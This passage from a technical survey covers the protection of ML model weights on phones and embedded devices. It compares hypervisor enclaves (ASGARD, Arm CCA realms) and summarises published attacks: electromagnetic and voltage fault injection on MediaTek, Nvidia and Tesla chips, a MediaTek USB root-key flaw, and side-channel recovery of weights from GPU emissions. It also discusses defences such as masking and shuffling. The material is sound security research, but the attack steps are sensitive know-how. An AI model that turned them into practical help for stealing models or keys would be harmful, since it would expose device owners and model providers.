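Moon and colleagues built ASGARD to avoid TrustZone's memory limit while still using the accelerator. It relies on pKVM (protected KVM), a hypervisor Google developed for Android. A hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and controls which memory each can use.

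pKVM splits this job in two. A large part stays with Android's kernel and decides how much memory and processor time each virtual machine gets. A small trusted part, with more privileges than the kernel, enforces the boundaries. Every page of memory has one owner, which may be Android, a virtual machine or the trusted part. Android can take a page back from a virtual machine at any time, but the trusted part wipes it first. If an attacker takes over Android, they can stop the virtual machine but can't read it.

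On its own, pKVM leaves the accelerator with Android. ASGARD adds a way to hand it over, and a model passes through the system in these steps:

1. Secure boot starts the trusted part of the hypervisor. Before an attacker can interfere, it takes control of the accelerator's reset switch and of the units that determine which memory each peripheral can reach.
2. Android loads the virtual machine's software. The machine starts only if the platform is genuine, the phone's bootloader is locked, and the model's provider has signed the software.
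3. The virtual machine receives one key for attestation and another for encrypting stored data. It proves its identity to the provider, which sends the model over an encrypted connection. On later starts, the machine decrypts its own stored copy.
4. The virtual machine asks for the accelerator. The hypervisor disconnects the accelerator from Android, resets it, and lets it reach only the virtual machine's memory.
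5. An app sends in an image or a text and gets back the result, such as a label. The machine withholds the confidence scores, which would help someone train an imitation.

The prototype runs Android 13 on a Rockchip RK3588S, a commercially available chip with an accelerator, though the test system wasn't a phone. The virtual machine contains an ordinary Linux system, so it can use Rockchip's proprietary accelerator driver unchanged. Running that driver in the secure world would require rewriting it.

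A full Linux system also contains a lot of code, and a flaw in any of it could expose the model. The team started from Microdroid, Google's compact system for such virtual machines, and switched off 471 of its kernel's 915 configuration options. This and cuts to the other files reduced the image from 28.0 MB to 17.4 MB. The trusted part of the hypervisor grew from 12,000 lines of code to a little over 14,000.

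The main cause of slowdown is exits, when the virtual machine has to hand control back to Android. When the accelerator reaches an operation it doesn't support, it interrupts the main processor. Android receives the interrupt first and passes it on, which takes 3.7 times as long as delivering it without protection. ASGARD therefore reorders the work so that the main processor can do several unsupported operations in one go. The table compares protected and unprotected inference for six models on the same accelerator.

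| Model | Exits, usual order | Exits, new order | Change in time, usual order | Change in time, new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 (images) | 1 | 1 | +1.39% | No reordering possible |
| InceptionV3 (images) | 10 | 10 | +2.62% | No reordering possible |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 (objects) | 13 | 2 | +3.47% | −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 (objects) | 18 | 10 | +2.11% | +0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder (text) | 26 | 16 | +15.16% | +6.07% |
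| Lite Transformer decoder (text) | 38 | 20 | +33.88% | +3.26% |

In the best case, the protected model was slightly faster than the unprotected one, probably because only the protected version had the new order, which might speed up the unprotected model as well. Protection itself probably slowed the model by a few per cent once the team had reduced the exits.

All of these models are small. The four that benefited from reordering need between about 4 and 55 MB of memory, and the virtual machine had 512 MB. The text models processed 16 tokens, and the decoder ran a single generation step. The overhead might be quite different for a 1.5 GB language model that writes long answers. A virtual machine can be given that much memory, though, which the usual TrustZone configuration doesn't allow.

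An app developer can't install ASGARD, because it changes the hypervisor, which comes with the phone. Each chip also needs its own code for resetting the accelerator and limiting its access to memory. The team found that the accelerator in Google's Pixel 6 can be reset only through the secure world's operating system. They think ASGARD could be ported to this phone, but with a slower reset and more trusted code.

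### Realms under Arm CCA

Arm CCA would have the processor protect similar virtual machines, called realms. It adds two worlds to TrustZone's normal and secure ones: a realm world for the virtual machines and a root world for the firmware that controls the other worlds. The hardware checks every memory access against the current world, so software in the normal and secure worlds can't reach realm memory. A flaw in the manufacturer's secure-world software would therefore not expose a model in a realm, but it could expose one in ASGARD, because on current chips the secure world can read all of the normal world's memory, including the hypervisor's.

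The hypervisor still assigns memory and processor time to each realm, but a small piece of firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, carries out the hypervisor's requests and rejects any that would break the isolation. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor has about 27,000 lines of code and the hypervisor about 300,000. A realm can use as much memory as the phone has free, and it can run existing software unchanged. Outside developers don't need an agreement with the manufacturer to create one.

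The phone starts a realm from a public software image that contains no secrets, and the provider sends the weights only after attestation.

Researchers have had to estimate the overhead of realms without real hardware. In 2024, Siby and colleagues ran an image classifier in Arm's simulator and found that a realm needed 1.7 times as many instructions as an ordinary virtual machine. In 2025, Abdollahi and colleagues tested eight models in the simulator, from a 9 MB image classifier to TinyLlama, a chat model of about 1.2 GB. Realms needed at most 22% more instructions. Neither result measures the difference in running time, because the simulator doesn't accurately reproduce caches or memory delays.

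That second study also tested membership inference with the weights hidden in the realm, so that an attacker could only send inputs and see the answers. The attacks succeeded 8.3% less often on average than with full access to the model. This is a modest gain for the people in the training data, but the model's owner gains much more because the attacker no longer gets the weights.

AgenTEE is the first of these projects to measure running time. It protects an agent, a language model that plans tasks and uses other programs to carry them out. The agent's instructions, the model and the other programs may belong to different companies that don't trust one another, so AgenTEE puts each in its own realm. The realms exchange messages through shared memory that the phone's operating system can't read.

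The team ran it on a Radxa Rock 5B, a small development board, with OpenCCA, an open-source prototype that imitates CCA. With a 773 MB version of Llama 3.2, a typical chatbot query took 290 seconds, compared with 278 using ordinary Linux processes. Across two models and two kinds of agent, the complete response took at most 5.14% longer. Nearly five minutes per answer is far too slow for a phone, but the realms account for little of that time. The board is weak, and the model ran only on its main processor. A planned extension to CCA would let realms use accelerators.

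No phone on sale had CCA in April 2026, when Abdollahi and colleagues reported in their AgenTEE paper that no CCA hardware was commercially available. Even a phone with a processor of Arm's current generation, Armv9-A, may not support CCA, because CCA is an extension to that architecture. ASGARD has the advantage of working on older chips.

### Which attackers the designs exclude

All of these systems defend against software outside the enclave, including a hostile operating system. Their assumptions about other attackers differ somewhat.

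| Design | Attackers it excludes or has to trust |
|---|---|
| DarkneTZ and ShadowNet | Physical tampering and side channels, according to Moon and colleagues |
| WebAssembly in OP-TEE | Side channels, fault injection, invasive physical attacks, and anyone who interferes before or during provisioning |
| ASGARD | Physical tampering with the accelerator, its bus or its memory controls; side channels; anyone who controls the secure world |
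| GUARANTEE | Side channels |
| Whole models in CCA realms (2025) and AgenTEE | Physical attacks and side channels |

An enclave protects what is inside it against A2, the attacker in the Oak Ridge profiles who controls the software outside the enclave. This protection is valuable for app models because the extraction tools that copy decrypted models from memory all work through software on a phone that the attacker controls. An enclave around the whole model would stop them.

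ASGARD's enclave depends on pKVM, which isn't designed to stop someone with physical access to the hardware, so an owner who opens the phone could still probe the bus, as with TrustZone. Moon and colleagues expect CCA to help against bus probing because it encrypts the memory of realms. Encryption wouldn't help against someone who uses a fault attack to take over the phone's highest privilege level, because the firmware at that level enforces isolation in both TrustZone and CCA.

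Side channels are harder to judge. Huang and colleagues describe one attack that identified a model's architecture from a phone's power consumption, and another that used traces in the processor's cache. Most such attacks reveal the architecture or help to train an imitation of the model. According to Moon and colleagues, those that recover the weights tend to need physical access, which a phone's owner has.

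ASGARD also leaves Android some ways to observe the model. Android receives the accelerator's interrupts first, so it can tell when the model reaches an unsupported operation, and the time between interrupts gives hints about the layers in between. Android also controls the accelerator's clock. An attacker who slowed the clock might make a faint leak easier to measure, perhaps enough to expose weights, but the team left that experiment for later work.

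## A MediaTek phone chip taken over with electromagnetic pulses

ASGARD and the other enclave designs for Android phones do not try to defend against physical attacks. *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes how the security laboratory of Ledger, which makes hardware wallets (small devices that store cryptocurrency keys), used such an attack to take complete control of a recent phone chip. The work lasted from February to early May 2025.

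The chip was MediaTek's Dimensity 7300 (MT6878), the main processor in many Android phones. The laboratory, the Donjon, usually used its tools on microcontrollers, which are much simpler. It chose the Dimensity 7300 to test whether the same tools would work on a modern phone processor, made on a 4-nanometre process.

### What the pulse disturbs

A burst of current through a small coil creates an electromagnetic pulse. If the coil is just above a chip, the pulse can make the processor skip an instruction or corrupt a value. The program stays the same, but the processor briefly runs it incorrectly and may skip part of a security check.

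The team unscrewed the main circuit board from the phone, powered it from a laboratory supply that a computer could switch on and off, and connected to the chip's serial port. One open-source device produced the pulses and another controlled their timing. Voltage glitching, which researchers have used on car computers, usually requires changes to the circuit board, but electromagnetic pulses don't. The team also left the chip's packaging closed, so the attack is closer to Oak Ridge profile A3 (someone who has captured a device) than to A4 (someone who can open the chip).

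The attack targeted the boot ROM, which normally loads the next program, the preloader, from flash and checks its signature. If the boot ROM finds no valid preloader, it accepts diagnostic commands over a cable. These include commands to read and write memory, but only at a short list of addresses.

The team first asked the chip to read a forbidden address and fired a pulse during the check. The chip sent all of the boot ROM's code and working memory at once, though the team had hoped only to get the code piece by piece. This showed them where the boot ROM stores the location of the code it will run after finishing a command. They then used a pulse to get a forbidden write past the check and overwrote that stored location so the processor would run their own code.

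### How long the attack takes

Ledger reports a success rate of 0.1% to 1% at about one attempt a second, which allows about 600 attempts in ten minutes. The team restarts the chip after each failure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the average number of attempts needed is 1/*p*, and the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Success rate per attempt | Average wait | Chance of success within 10 minutes | Time for a 95% chance |
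|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17 minutes | 45% | 50 minutes |
| 0.5% | 3.3 minutes | 95% | 10 minutes |
| 1% | 1.7 minutes | 99.8% | 5 minutes |

Ledger's estimate of "a few minutes" fits the higher success rates in the range better than the lower ones. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants a model's weights, because a computer can keep repeating the attempts, and eight hours would make success practically certain even if only 0.1% of them work.

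These times don't include preparation. The team spent about three months on the project, which included finding the right coil position, pulse length and timing. Another attacker can start from the published method but still has to open a phone and adjust the equipment. Ledger doesn't report how well the settings work on other phones, though an attacker who wants a model installed on many phones needs to break into only one of them.

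### Why an update can't fix it

Like Apple, MediaTek can't change the boot ROM in chips it has already made. Updating Android or the preloader doesn't help, because the attacker takes control before either one starts.

The checkm8 exploit used a programming mistake, which Apple could correct in its next design, but MediaTek's address check works as intended until the pulse disturbs it. A new boot ROM would have to tolerate processor errors, for example by running each check twice. If the attacker then needed two independent successes in the same attempt, the success rate would be squared, falling to between 0.0001% and 0.01%, and the average wait would rise to between 2.8 hours and 11.6 days. That would discourage most thieves, but perhaps not someone trying to steal a valuable model.

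### What control of EL3 exposes

Arm processors of this kind have four privilege levels. Apps run at EL0, the operating system's kernel at EL1 and a hypervisor at EL2. Code at EL3, the highest level, switches the processor between the normal and secure worlds and can change which memory each world can access. The boot ROM runs at EL3, so the team's code did too.

TrustZone therefore can't protect secrets from this attacker. Quarkslab's *Attacking the Samsung Galaxy A Boot Chain* describes an attack that gained similar control of another phone by combining several software flaws, including one in the secure monitor, the program that normally runs at EL3. The researchers could then read anything in the secure world's memory, including keys from Android's Keystore, which stores keys for apps. The same access would expose any model that the secure world had decrypted.

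An attacker who controls EL3 can also compromise protected virtual machines, such as ASGARD's, by replacing their hypervisor before it starts or reading its memory afterwards. Arm CCA's realms are vulnerable too, because their isolation also depends on firmware at EL3.

Ledger did not extract a model or a key in this experiment. When the boot ROM is running, the phone hasn't yet loaded or decrypted any model. To steal one, an attacker would have to start altered versions of the later boot software, let the phone load the model as usual, and then copy the weights from memory. This takes more engineering, but no later check on the main processor could reliably stop it, because the attacker can alter the software that makes the check.

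Attestation has the same weakness if it depends on the main processor. The altered software could report the approved version's fingerprints, and the model's owner would then release the key to a compromised phone. To detect the change, the owner would need evidence from separate hardware that measures the boot software without relying on the main processor.

### A second flaw in the same chip

In March 2026, Ledger announced a much faster attack on Nothing's CMF Phone 1, which uses the Dimensity 7300. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the team connected the phone to a laptop by USB and broke its basic protections within 45 seconds, without starting Android. They recovered the PIN, decrypted the storage and extracted the recovery phrases of several cryptocurrency wallets.

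Some accounts have confused the two attacks. BlockEden.xyz's *45 Seconds to Drain Your Wallet* attributes the March demonstration to an electromagnetic pulse and concludes that no update can fix the flaw. But the demonstration didn't involve a pulse, and Ledger's chief technology officer said the flaw "can be patched", according to The Block's *Ledger researchers expose Android flaw enabling wallet seed theft in seconds* (2026).

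The abstract of the Recon talk *Forgotten TEE keys in plain sight* (2026) traces the flaw to the USB protocol for installing software on MediaTek phones. Without any authentication, the protocol gave out all the data needed to derive the enclave's root key, from which the enclave derives its other device-bound keys. The researchers could therefore calculate the storage keys on another computer and try PINs there until they found the right one. They also needed a copy of the encrypted flash, which they could get over USB on some models but only by opening the phone on others.

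| | Pulse attack | USB attack |
|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2025 | March 2026 |
| Location of the weakness | Boot ROM | Preloader |
| Equipment | Opened phone, coil and timing equipment | Computer and USB cable; on some models, equipment to read the flash |
| Time once prepared | About 2 to 17 minutes on average | 45 seconds in the demonstration |
| What the attacker gets | Control of the main processor at EL3 | The enclave's root key |
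| Can an update fix it? | No | Yes |

MediaTek's *March 2026 Product Security Bulletin* (2026) lists the USB flaw as CVE-2026-20435 and names 35 affected chips, including the MT6878. The company sent device makers a fix in January, according to Android Authority's *Security researchers broke into a MediaTek-powered Nothing phone in just 45 seconds*. The USB flaw is separate from the one exploited with electromagnetic pulses, but the research was connected, as Ledger says it investigated the phone's encryption after gaining low-level access to the chip.

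The USB attack could expose a stored model without anyone breaking into a running enclave. In the TrustZone system that Wang and colleagues built, the stored model's secrecy depends on a hardware-protected key. If a similar design on an affected phone derived its key from the exposed root key, the phone's owner could decrypt the model on a laptop, even if the enclave's software had no flaw. Trustonic, which makes that software, told Android Authority that the same version is unaffected on other companies' chips.

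INCIBE's *CVE-2026-20435* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a medium severity score of 4.6. The score reflects the attacker's need for physical access, which makes the flaw less dangerous to most users because a thief would first have to steal their phones. That requirement does little to protect a model's owner when the attacker has bought the phone.

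Such an attacker can also decline the update. The model's owner could refuse to send the model to phones with old software, but an attacker who extracts the root key before updating may still be able to use it afterwards. Phones also need to reject old software that still has a valid signature. In *Not To Be Trusted*, researchers who controlled Android on a Redmi phone loaded an outdated program into its secure world and used a known bug to run their own code there. The phone accepted the program because it didn't check the version.

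### What a secure element could still protect

A secure element is a separate chip built to store keys and resist physical attacks, like the chip in a bank card. It has its own processor and boot ROM, while an enclave on the main chip shares them with the rest of the phone. Someone who controls EL3 can send requests to the secure element but can't read its memory. If the secure element limits PIN guesses, a thief still has to get past that limit.

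Ledger argues that people should keep valuable keys in secure elements. It has a commercial interest because it sells devices built around them, but its laboratory has also published attacks on such chips. Hériveaux (2022), in *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element*, reports three new vulnerabilities in the ATECC608B, which Microchip had released after the laboratory broke two earlier versions with lasers. One of those attacks used two laser faults, so a defence that requires two successful faults doesn't always stop an attacker.

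*DeepCover DS28C36*, by Abdellatif and Hériveaux, describes the laboratory's double laser fault attack on a security chip from Analog Devices. Coinkite uses this chip in its Coldcard Mk4 wallet. In *Donjon Faults SE2 on Mk4*, Coinkite replies that the wallet's master secret was safe because an attacker would have to break all three of the wallet's chips to recover it. Laser attacks generally require opening the chip's packaging, so they need more skill and equipment than the pulse attack on the phone.

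Even an unbreakable secure element couldn't run a large language model. These chips typically have a slow processor and a few megabytes of storage at most. At 4 bits per weight, 4 MB holds only 8 million weights. The phone could store the encrypted weights and send them to the secure element as needed, but the connection would be too slow. At 1 MB a second, transferring a small 1.5 GB language model would take 25 minutes, and the phone would have to repeat the transfer for every token.

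A secure element can protect a model's decryption key, but not the weights while the model is running. To run the model at a reasonable speed, the phone has to decrypt the weights for its main processor or accelerator, where an attacker with EL3 control can copy them. Splitting the key between several chips, as Coinkite does, makes the stored model harder to decrypt, but the attacker can still copy the weights once the phone loads them.

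Some Android phones have special hardware for decrypting files. Android Open Source Project's *Hardware-wrapped keys* describes a design in which this hardware receives the file key wrapped (encrypted) and software cannot access the raw key. This would stop an attacker from taking the key to another computer. But someone who controls the main processor could use the hardware to decrypt the model file and then copy the result.

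A secure element also depends on the device around it. Zetter (2026) reports in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* that thieves stole about $102 million in cryptocurrency through hardware implants in Ledger's own wallets, some of which came from an authorised reseller.

### MediaTek's reply

MediaTek told Ledger that electromagnetic attacks are "out of scope for the MT6878 chipset". The company designed the chip for consumer products, not for finance or for hardware security modules, the specialised machines that protect an organisation's cryptographic keys. It did not specifically harden the chip against these attacks and said makers of products such as hardware wallets should add their own countermeasures.

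This position is defensible for a phone chip, because few thieves would dismantle a phone and set up a coil to read a stranger's messages, and extra protection would make every chip more expensive.

The distinction between consumer products and finance is less convincing, because people use ordinary phones for banking and payments. BlockEden.xyz notes that the Solana Seeker, a phone sold for storing cryptocurrency keys, relies on this chip to protect them. MediaTek also had reason to expect such attacks, because NCC Group's *There's a Hole in Your SoC* had already shown that glitching the boot ROM of an older MediaTek chip, the MT8163V, could make it run an unsigned preloader. Apple's phones are consumer products too, and their Secure Enclave has defences against fault injection.

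App developers can't follow MediaTek's advice because they don't control the hardware in customers' phones, but a company that makes its own device can choose a hardened processor or shield the circuit board.

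## Nvidia's embedded AI computers and Tesla's driving computer

Nvidia's Jetson modules are small computers with a GPU, the kind device makers use to run vision models in robots, drones and smart cameras. Tesla's Autopilot computer does similar work in a car. Tesla used an Nvidia chip in it from 2016 and has designed its own since 2019. Researchers have found two ways to extract secrets from such machines. An attacker can disturb the chip during start-up so that it runs the attacker's software, or work out the model's weights from the GPU's electromagnetic emissions without changing the software.

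### The hidden bootloader in Nvidia's Tegra X2

The Tegra X2 is the main chip of the Jetson TX2 module, and Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and Hyundai have used it in cars. Hackers had already glitched its predecessor, the X1, in Nintendo's Switch console. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) tested whether the X2 had the same weakness and defeated its secure boot with cheap equipment.

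Nvidia lets device makers replace one of the later boot programs. The team used this to read the unprotected part of the boot ROM, where they found a bootloader that Nvidia uses for testing. The bootloader opens a serial port, accepts a program and runs it with the boot processor's highest privileges. It verifies a simple checksum but no signature. Only a check of the chip's fuses keeps the bootloader disabled on products that Nvidia sells, and a fault in either of two instructions in that check would enable it.

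To cause the fault, the team removed the capacitors that smooth the chip's supply voltage and soldered on a transistor that could briefly connect the supply line to ground. A voltage drop lasting about 11.3 microseconds worked best. Finding the right moment for it was harder. The first boot program under the team's control starts 172 milliseconds after a reset, which left 8.6 million moments to try in steps of 20 nanoseconds. One pass through them would have taken about 8.5 days. The team then found a signal that appears 4.42 milliseconds after the reset and always follows the fuse check. Using this signal cut a pass to about eight minutes.

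After roughly eight hours of searching for the right timing, the team had opened the bootloader twice. Once they knew the timing, they could open it in under ten seconds, and usually in under two. They extracted the whole boot ROM and the keys to Nvidia's next boot program, and decrypted that program. They could also read the fuse values, which would let an attacker decrypt the device maker's own boot software.

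The team didn't extract a model, but control of the boot process would let an attacker copy one from memory, as it would on the MediaTek phone. Because the glitch takes only seconds, a small circuit hidden on the board could also repeat it every time the computer starts.

Nvidia confirmed the flaw and told the team that all newer Tegra chips have countermeasures. For boards already in use, it suggested covering the sensitive parts with tough epoxy or metal and building capacitors into the circuit board itself. These measures slow attackers, but Bittner and colleagues point out that someone who needs to break only one device could move the chip to a board of their own design.

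### Tesla's Autopilot computer

A similar attack worked on Hardware 3, Tesla's first computer with its own chips. CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023) summarizes a talk at a congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. It describes how researchers from the Technical University of Berlin used a voltage glitch to gain root access, which is full control of the operating system. They could then extract any code and user data, including camera recordings that could help investigators after a crash. They also extracted a key, unique to that computer, that identifies it to Tesla's servers. The summary doesn't list the driving models among what they extracted.

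Slides from a later talk, *Glitching AP4*, give more detail about the models. They describe an attack by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues on Hardware 4, which Tesla introduced in 2023. When this computer starts, a security coprocessor loads Tesla's root certificate from a flash chip and compares its hash with a value fixed in ROM. The root certificate authenticates the other certificates, which authenticate the software. The team put their own root certificate on the flash chip, signed their own software with it, and glitched the coprocessor while it was comparing the hashes. If the coprocessor accepted the wrong certificate, every later check succeeded without another glitch, because the signatures were valid under the new root.

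The team controlled the glitch with a Raspberry Pi Pico, a cheap hobbyist board, and timed it by watching the traffic between the coprocessor and the flash chip. On the single chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 tries succeeded, or 0.49%. At 33 tries a second, the run lasted half an hour and produced a success about every six seconds. The electromagnetic attack on MediaTek's phone chip had a success rate in the same range, but Tesla's computer allowed 33 times as many tries a second. The team had to remove more components than on Hardware 3, but found no new mitigations.

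Tesla does encrypt the weights of its driving models, and the slides trace how the computer receives them:

1. Tesla's server encrypts the key to the weights for one particular computer and signs the message.
2. A safety coprocessor in the car verifies the signature and decrypts the key. It then encrypts the key again under one bound to the chip, and the computer saves it in flash.
3. When the driving software needs the model, the computer loads the encrypted weights into secure memory that belongs to the accelerator.
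4. The coprocessor recovers the key, and the computer decrypts the weights inside the secure memory, which they never leave.

The weakness is that the key is stored unencrypted in the safety coprocessor's memory, and the team lists it among the things an attacker can extract. Anyone with that key and a copy of the encrypted file could decrypt the weights on another computer. The slides identify the weights as the intellectual property most at risk, but they don't show a decrypted model.

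An enclave would not have stopped either boot attack because the attacker takes control before the enclave starts, as on the MediaTek phone. Tesla's secure accelerator memory already does part of an enclave's job. It kept the decrypted weights away from ordinary software but did not protect the key used to decrypt them.

The attack does not seem to have exposed the chip's root keys. They stay in key slots that only the encryption hardware can read, as with Apple's UID key, and Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend handling keys this way whenever possible. If the weights' key had also stayed in a slot, an attacker would have had to decrypt the weights on the car's own computer and then find a way to read them from secure memory.

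Attestation would not have helped much either, because the key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers can also be extracted. An attacker could probably use it to impersonate the car from another machine.

### Weights from a GPU's emissions

A GPU leaks information even when nobody has tampered with it. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered model weights from two Jetson modules with a small electromagnetic probe. They assume an attacker who has the device, knows the model's architecture and inputs, and can practise on an identical module.

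The attack relies on the way a GPU computes a convolution, the main operation in many vision models. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over an image. At each position, the GPU multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. It can't do all of this at once, so it keeps a running total, or partial sum:

*s*<sub>j</sub> = *s*<sub>j−1</sub> + *w*<sub>j</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>

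Here *x*<sub>j</sub> is an input and *w*<sub>j</sub> a weight. When the new total replaces the old one in a register, some of the register's bits flip, and the strength of the emissions depends slightly on how many. The attacker uses this as follows:

1. Run the model on a large number of known inputs and record the emissions each time. Each recording is a trace.
2. Take one unknown weight and go through all its possible values. For each value, calculate the partial sum it would produce in every trace and the number of bits that would flip.
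3. Compare these predictions with the measured emissions at the moment when the GPU updates the total.
4. Keep the value whose predictions correlate best with the measurements, and use it to calculate the next partial sum.

Suppose the register starts at zero and the weight is either 2 or 3. With an input of 5, a weight of 2 gives 10, which is 1010 in binary and flips two bits, while a weight of 3 gives 15, or 1111, and flips four. With an input of 11, the products are 22 (10110, which flips three bits) and 33 (100001, which flips two). The weight is therefore probably 2 if the emissions are stronger for the input of 11, and probably 3 if they are stronger for the input of 5.

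A real GPU runs many calculations at once, and the resulting noise hides this difference, so the attacker needs a great many traces. The team removed each module's heat sink, cooled the chip with a fan and placed the probe between capacitors beside the chip. They didn't open the chip's packaging, so the attack fits Oak Ridge profile A3 (device capture). The target model was EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier, which the team loaded with random weights.

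| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers |
| Traces needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record them | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

A camera that processes 30 frames a second would run 3 million inferences in 28 hours and 20 million in under eight days. Limiting the inference rate would therefore not stop the attack unless the limit also severely impaired the product.

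### The cost of a whole network

Calculating the weights takes far longer than recording the traces. Horvath and colleagues expect that attacking more layers would not require more traces, but each weight still needs its own calculation. At six minutes each, a million weights would take 11.4 years on one graphics card. EfficientNet-B0 has about 5.3 million parameters, so the whole model would take about 60 years, or 22 days on 1,000 cards if the work divided perfectly. The team considers this beyond its own means but within those of a well-funded company or state.

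The estimate applies to 16-bit weights. With 8-bit weights, the GPU adds four products to the total in one instruction, so from the second layer on, an attacker would have to guess four weights together, with 4.3 billion possible combinations instead of 256. The attacker could guess one weight at a time if the inputs made the other three products zero, but nobody has shown that an attacker can produce such inputs deep inside a network. For this reason, the team recovered only the first layer on the Orin Nano. An error in an early layer would also make the predictions for later layers wrong.

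The same arithmetic makes the attack impractical against large language models, since an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 91,000 years on one card. Language models also turn each word or part of a word into a fixed list of numbers before the first layer, so an attacker can't freely choose that layer's inputs to make the attack easier.

The number of traces needed has fallen quickly, though. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, the matrix multiplication units that most current models use. GPU threads run in groups of 32, and this attack predicts the emissions of a whole group instead of a single thread. It recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network, using about 100,000 traces on average. Combining three moments that depend on the same weight reduced this to about 10,000 in the best example. At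 the earlier recording speed on this module, 100,000 traces would take about 48 minutes. The attack still needs chosen inputs, and extracting a whole model remains hard because it takes so much computation.

An attacker may not need the whole model. Many developers adapt an open language model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The original model is public, so only the additional weights are secret. Horvath and colleagues see these as a more realistic target than a whole model, but they haven't extracted a complete set.

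The researchers also tried the attack from further away, recording 2 million traces of a small Llama model with an antenna one metre from a desktop graphics card, behind glass. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a calculation, and ranked 5,106 candidates for the eighth. In three tests, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. This shows that information about the weights can be picked up at that distance, but the researchers don't consider the attack practical.

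Nvidia acknowledged the BarraCUDA findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines for preventing physical access. A factory can do this by locking its cabinets, but a company that sells cameras to the public can't, because the buyers have the devices.

### Layer settings and images from Google's Edge TPU

BarraCUDA's attacker has to know the model's architecture first. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) found in *TPUXtract* that emissions can reveal that too. They tested Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for neural networks whose internal design Google doesn't publish. They scanned the chip's surface with a probe, worked out that the chip ran at 500 MHz, and placed the probe where the signal was strongest.

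They then reconstructed the model one layer at a time. For each layer, they ran candidate versions on the same kind of chip and looked for the one whose emissions best matched the recording. If each of ten layers had 1,000 possible settings, testing complete models would take up to 10<sup>30</sup> tests, while going layer by layer would take at most 10,000. The method recovered the type, size and other settings of each layer with 99.91% accuracy on models including MobileNet V3 and ResNet-50, but it didn't recover any weights. According to NC State, the team's university, the researchers reported the vulnerability to Google.

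The user's data can leak from the same chip. *Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, 2026) used a generative neural network to reconstruct input images from measurements of the Edge TPU's emissions. The paper tested several model architectures and warns that such devices often process faces and medical images. The attacker has to take the measurements while the device is processing someone else's data, which is much harder to arrange than probing a device the attacker has bought.

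### Defences that change the calculation

Even an enclave with encrypted memory would not have stopped the attacks that used emissions, because the attackers never read the weights from memory. At most, an enclave that received images directly from a camera could make these attacks harder by hiding the exact input values from the attacker. A defence has to change the calculation so that its emissions no longer depend on the weights.

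Masking splits each secret value into random shares. A weight of 7 might become 45 and −38. With an input of 3, the chip calculates 135 and −114 separately, then adds them to get 21, which is 7 × 3. The chip picks new shares each time, so neither calculation has a fixed relation to the weight. An attacker can still combine measurements of both shares, but needs more traces.

Multiplication is easier to mask than replacing negative numbers with zero, which many networks do between layers. For that step, the chip must determine the sign of the sum without ever combining the shares. This requires special circuits, which account for much of the 4.7- to 5.4-fold increase in chip area times delay that Oesch and colleagues cite. A masked design might, for example, need twice the area and take about two and a half times as long. Nobody can add these circuits to a Jetson that is already in a product.

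Shuffling adds less overhead. The chip performs its multiplications in a random order, so the attacker doesn't know which weight is responsible for the emissions at a given moment. With nine equally likely positions, the correlation falls to about a ninth, and the attack needs roughly 81 times as many traces as it would without shuffling. An attacker who adds together the measurements from all nine positions can reduce that to about nine times as many.

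The shuffled order can also leak. Oesch and colleagues describe two studies that recovered it from side-channel traces, which completely removes the protection. Researchers disagree about where shuffling is possible. The BarraCUDA paper suggests it for GPUs, but Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) argue in *No TPU Left Behind* that shuffling assumes operations run one after another and doesn't suit chips that run many at once.

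A third idea is to keep changing the weights without changing the model's answers. Suppose that a layer computes *h* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the next layer computes *z* = *Vh* + *c*. The device picks a matrix *P* that reorders the neurons and a matrix *D* that multiplies each one by a positive number. It then uses these weights instead:

*W*′ = *DPW*, *b*′ = *DPb*, *V*′ = *VP*<sup>T</sup>*D*<sup>−1</sup>

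The next layer reverses both changes exactly. In the smallest example, two neurons receive a single input of 5, and all the biases (*b* and *c*) are zero. The device swaps the neurons, then doubles the one that is now first and triples the other.

| | Incoming weight | Neuron's value | Outgoing weight | Contribution to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first neuron | 2 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
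| Original, second neuron | 4 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Changed, first neuron | 8 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Changed, second neuron | 6 | 30 | 1 | 30 |

The answer is 50 both times. An attacker who measures the first neuron sees the effects of a weight of 2 before the change and 8 after it, so averaging across the two doesn't reveal either weight.

The protection depends on how often the device changes the weights. If it changes them only at start-up, an attacker can leave it running for a day and record BarraCUDA's 3 million traces with the same weights. Kraken's 100,000 traces would take less than an hour. Any complete set of changed weights is a working copy of the model, so the attacker doesn't need the original ones. Changing the weights before every inference avoids this but takes time and memory.

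The transformation also leaves the sign of every weight unchanged, and it doesn't work exactly with some common alternatives to ReLU or with the rounding in 8-bit models. Oesch and colleagues traced the idea to a 2024 patent application, and they consider whether the transformation adds anything to masking and shuffling an open question.

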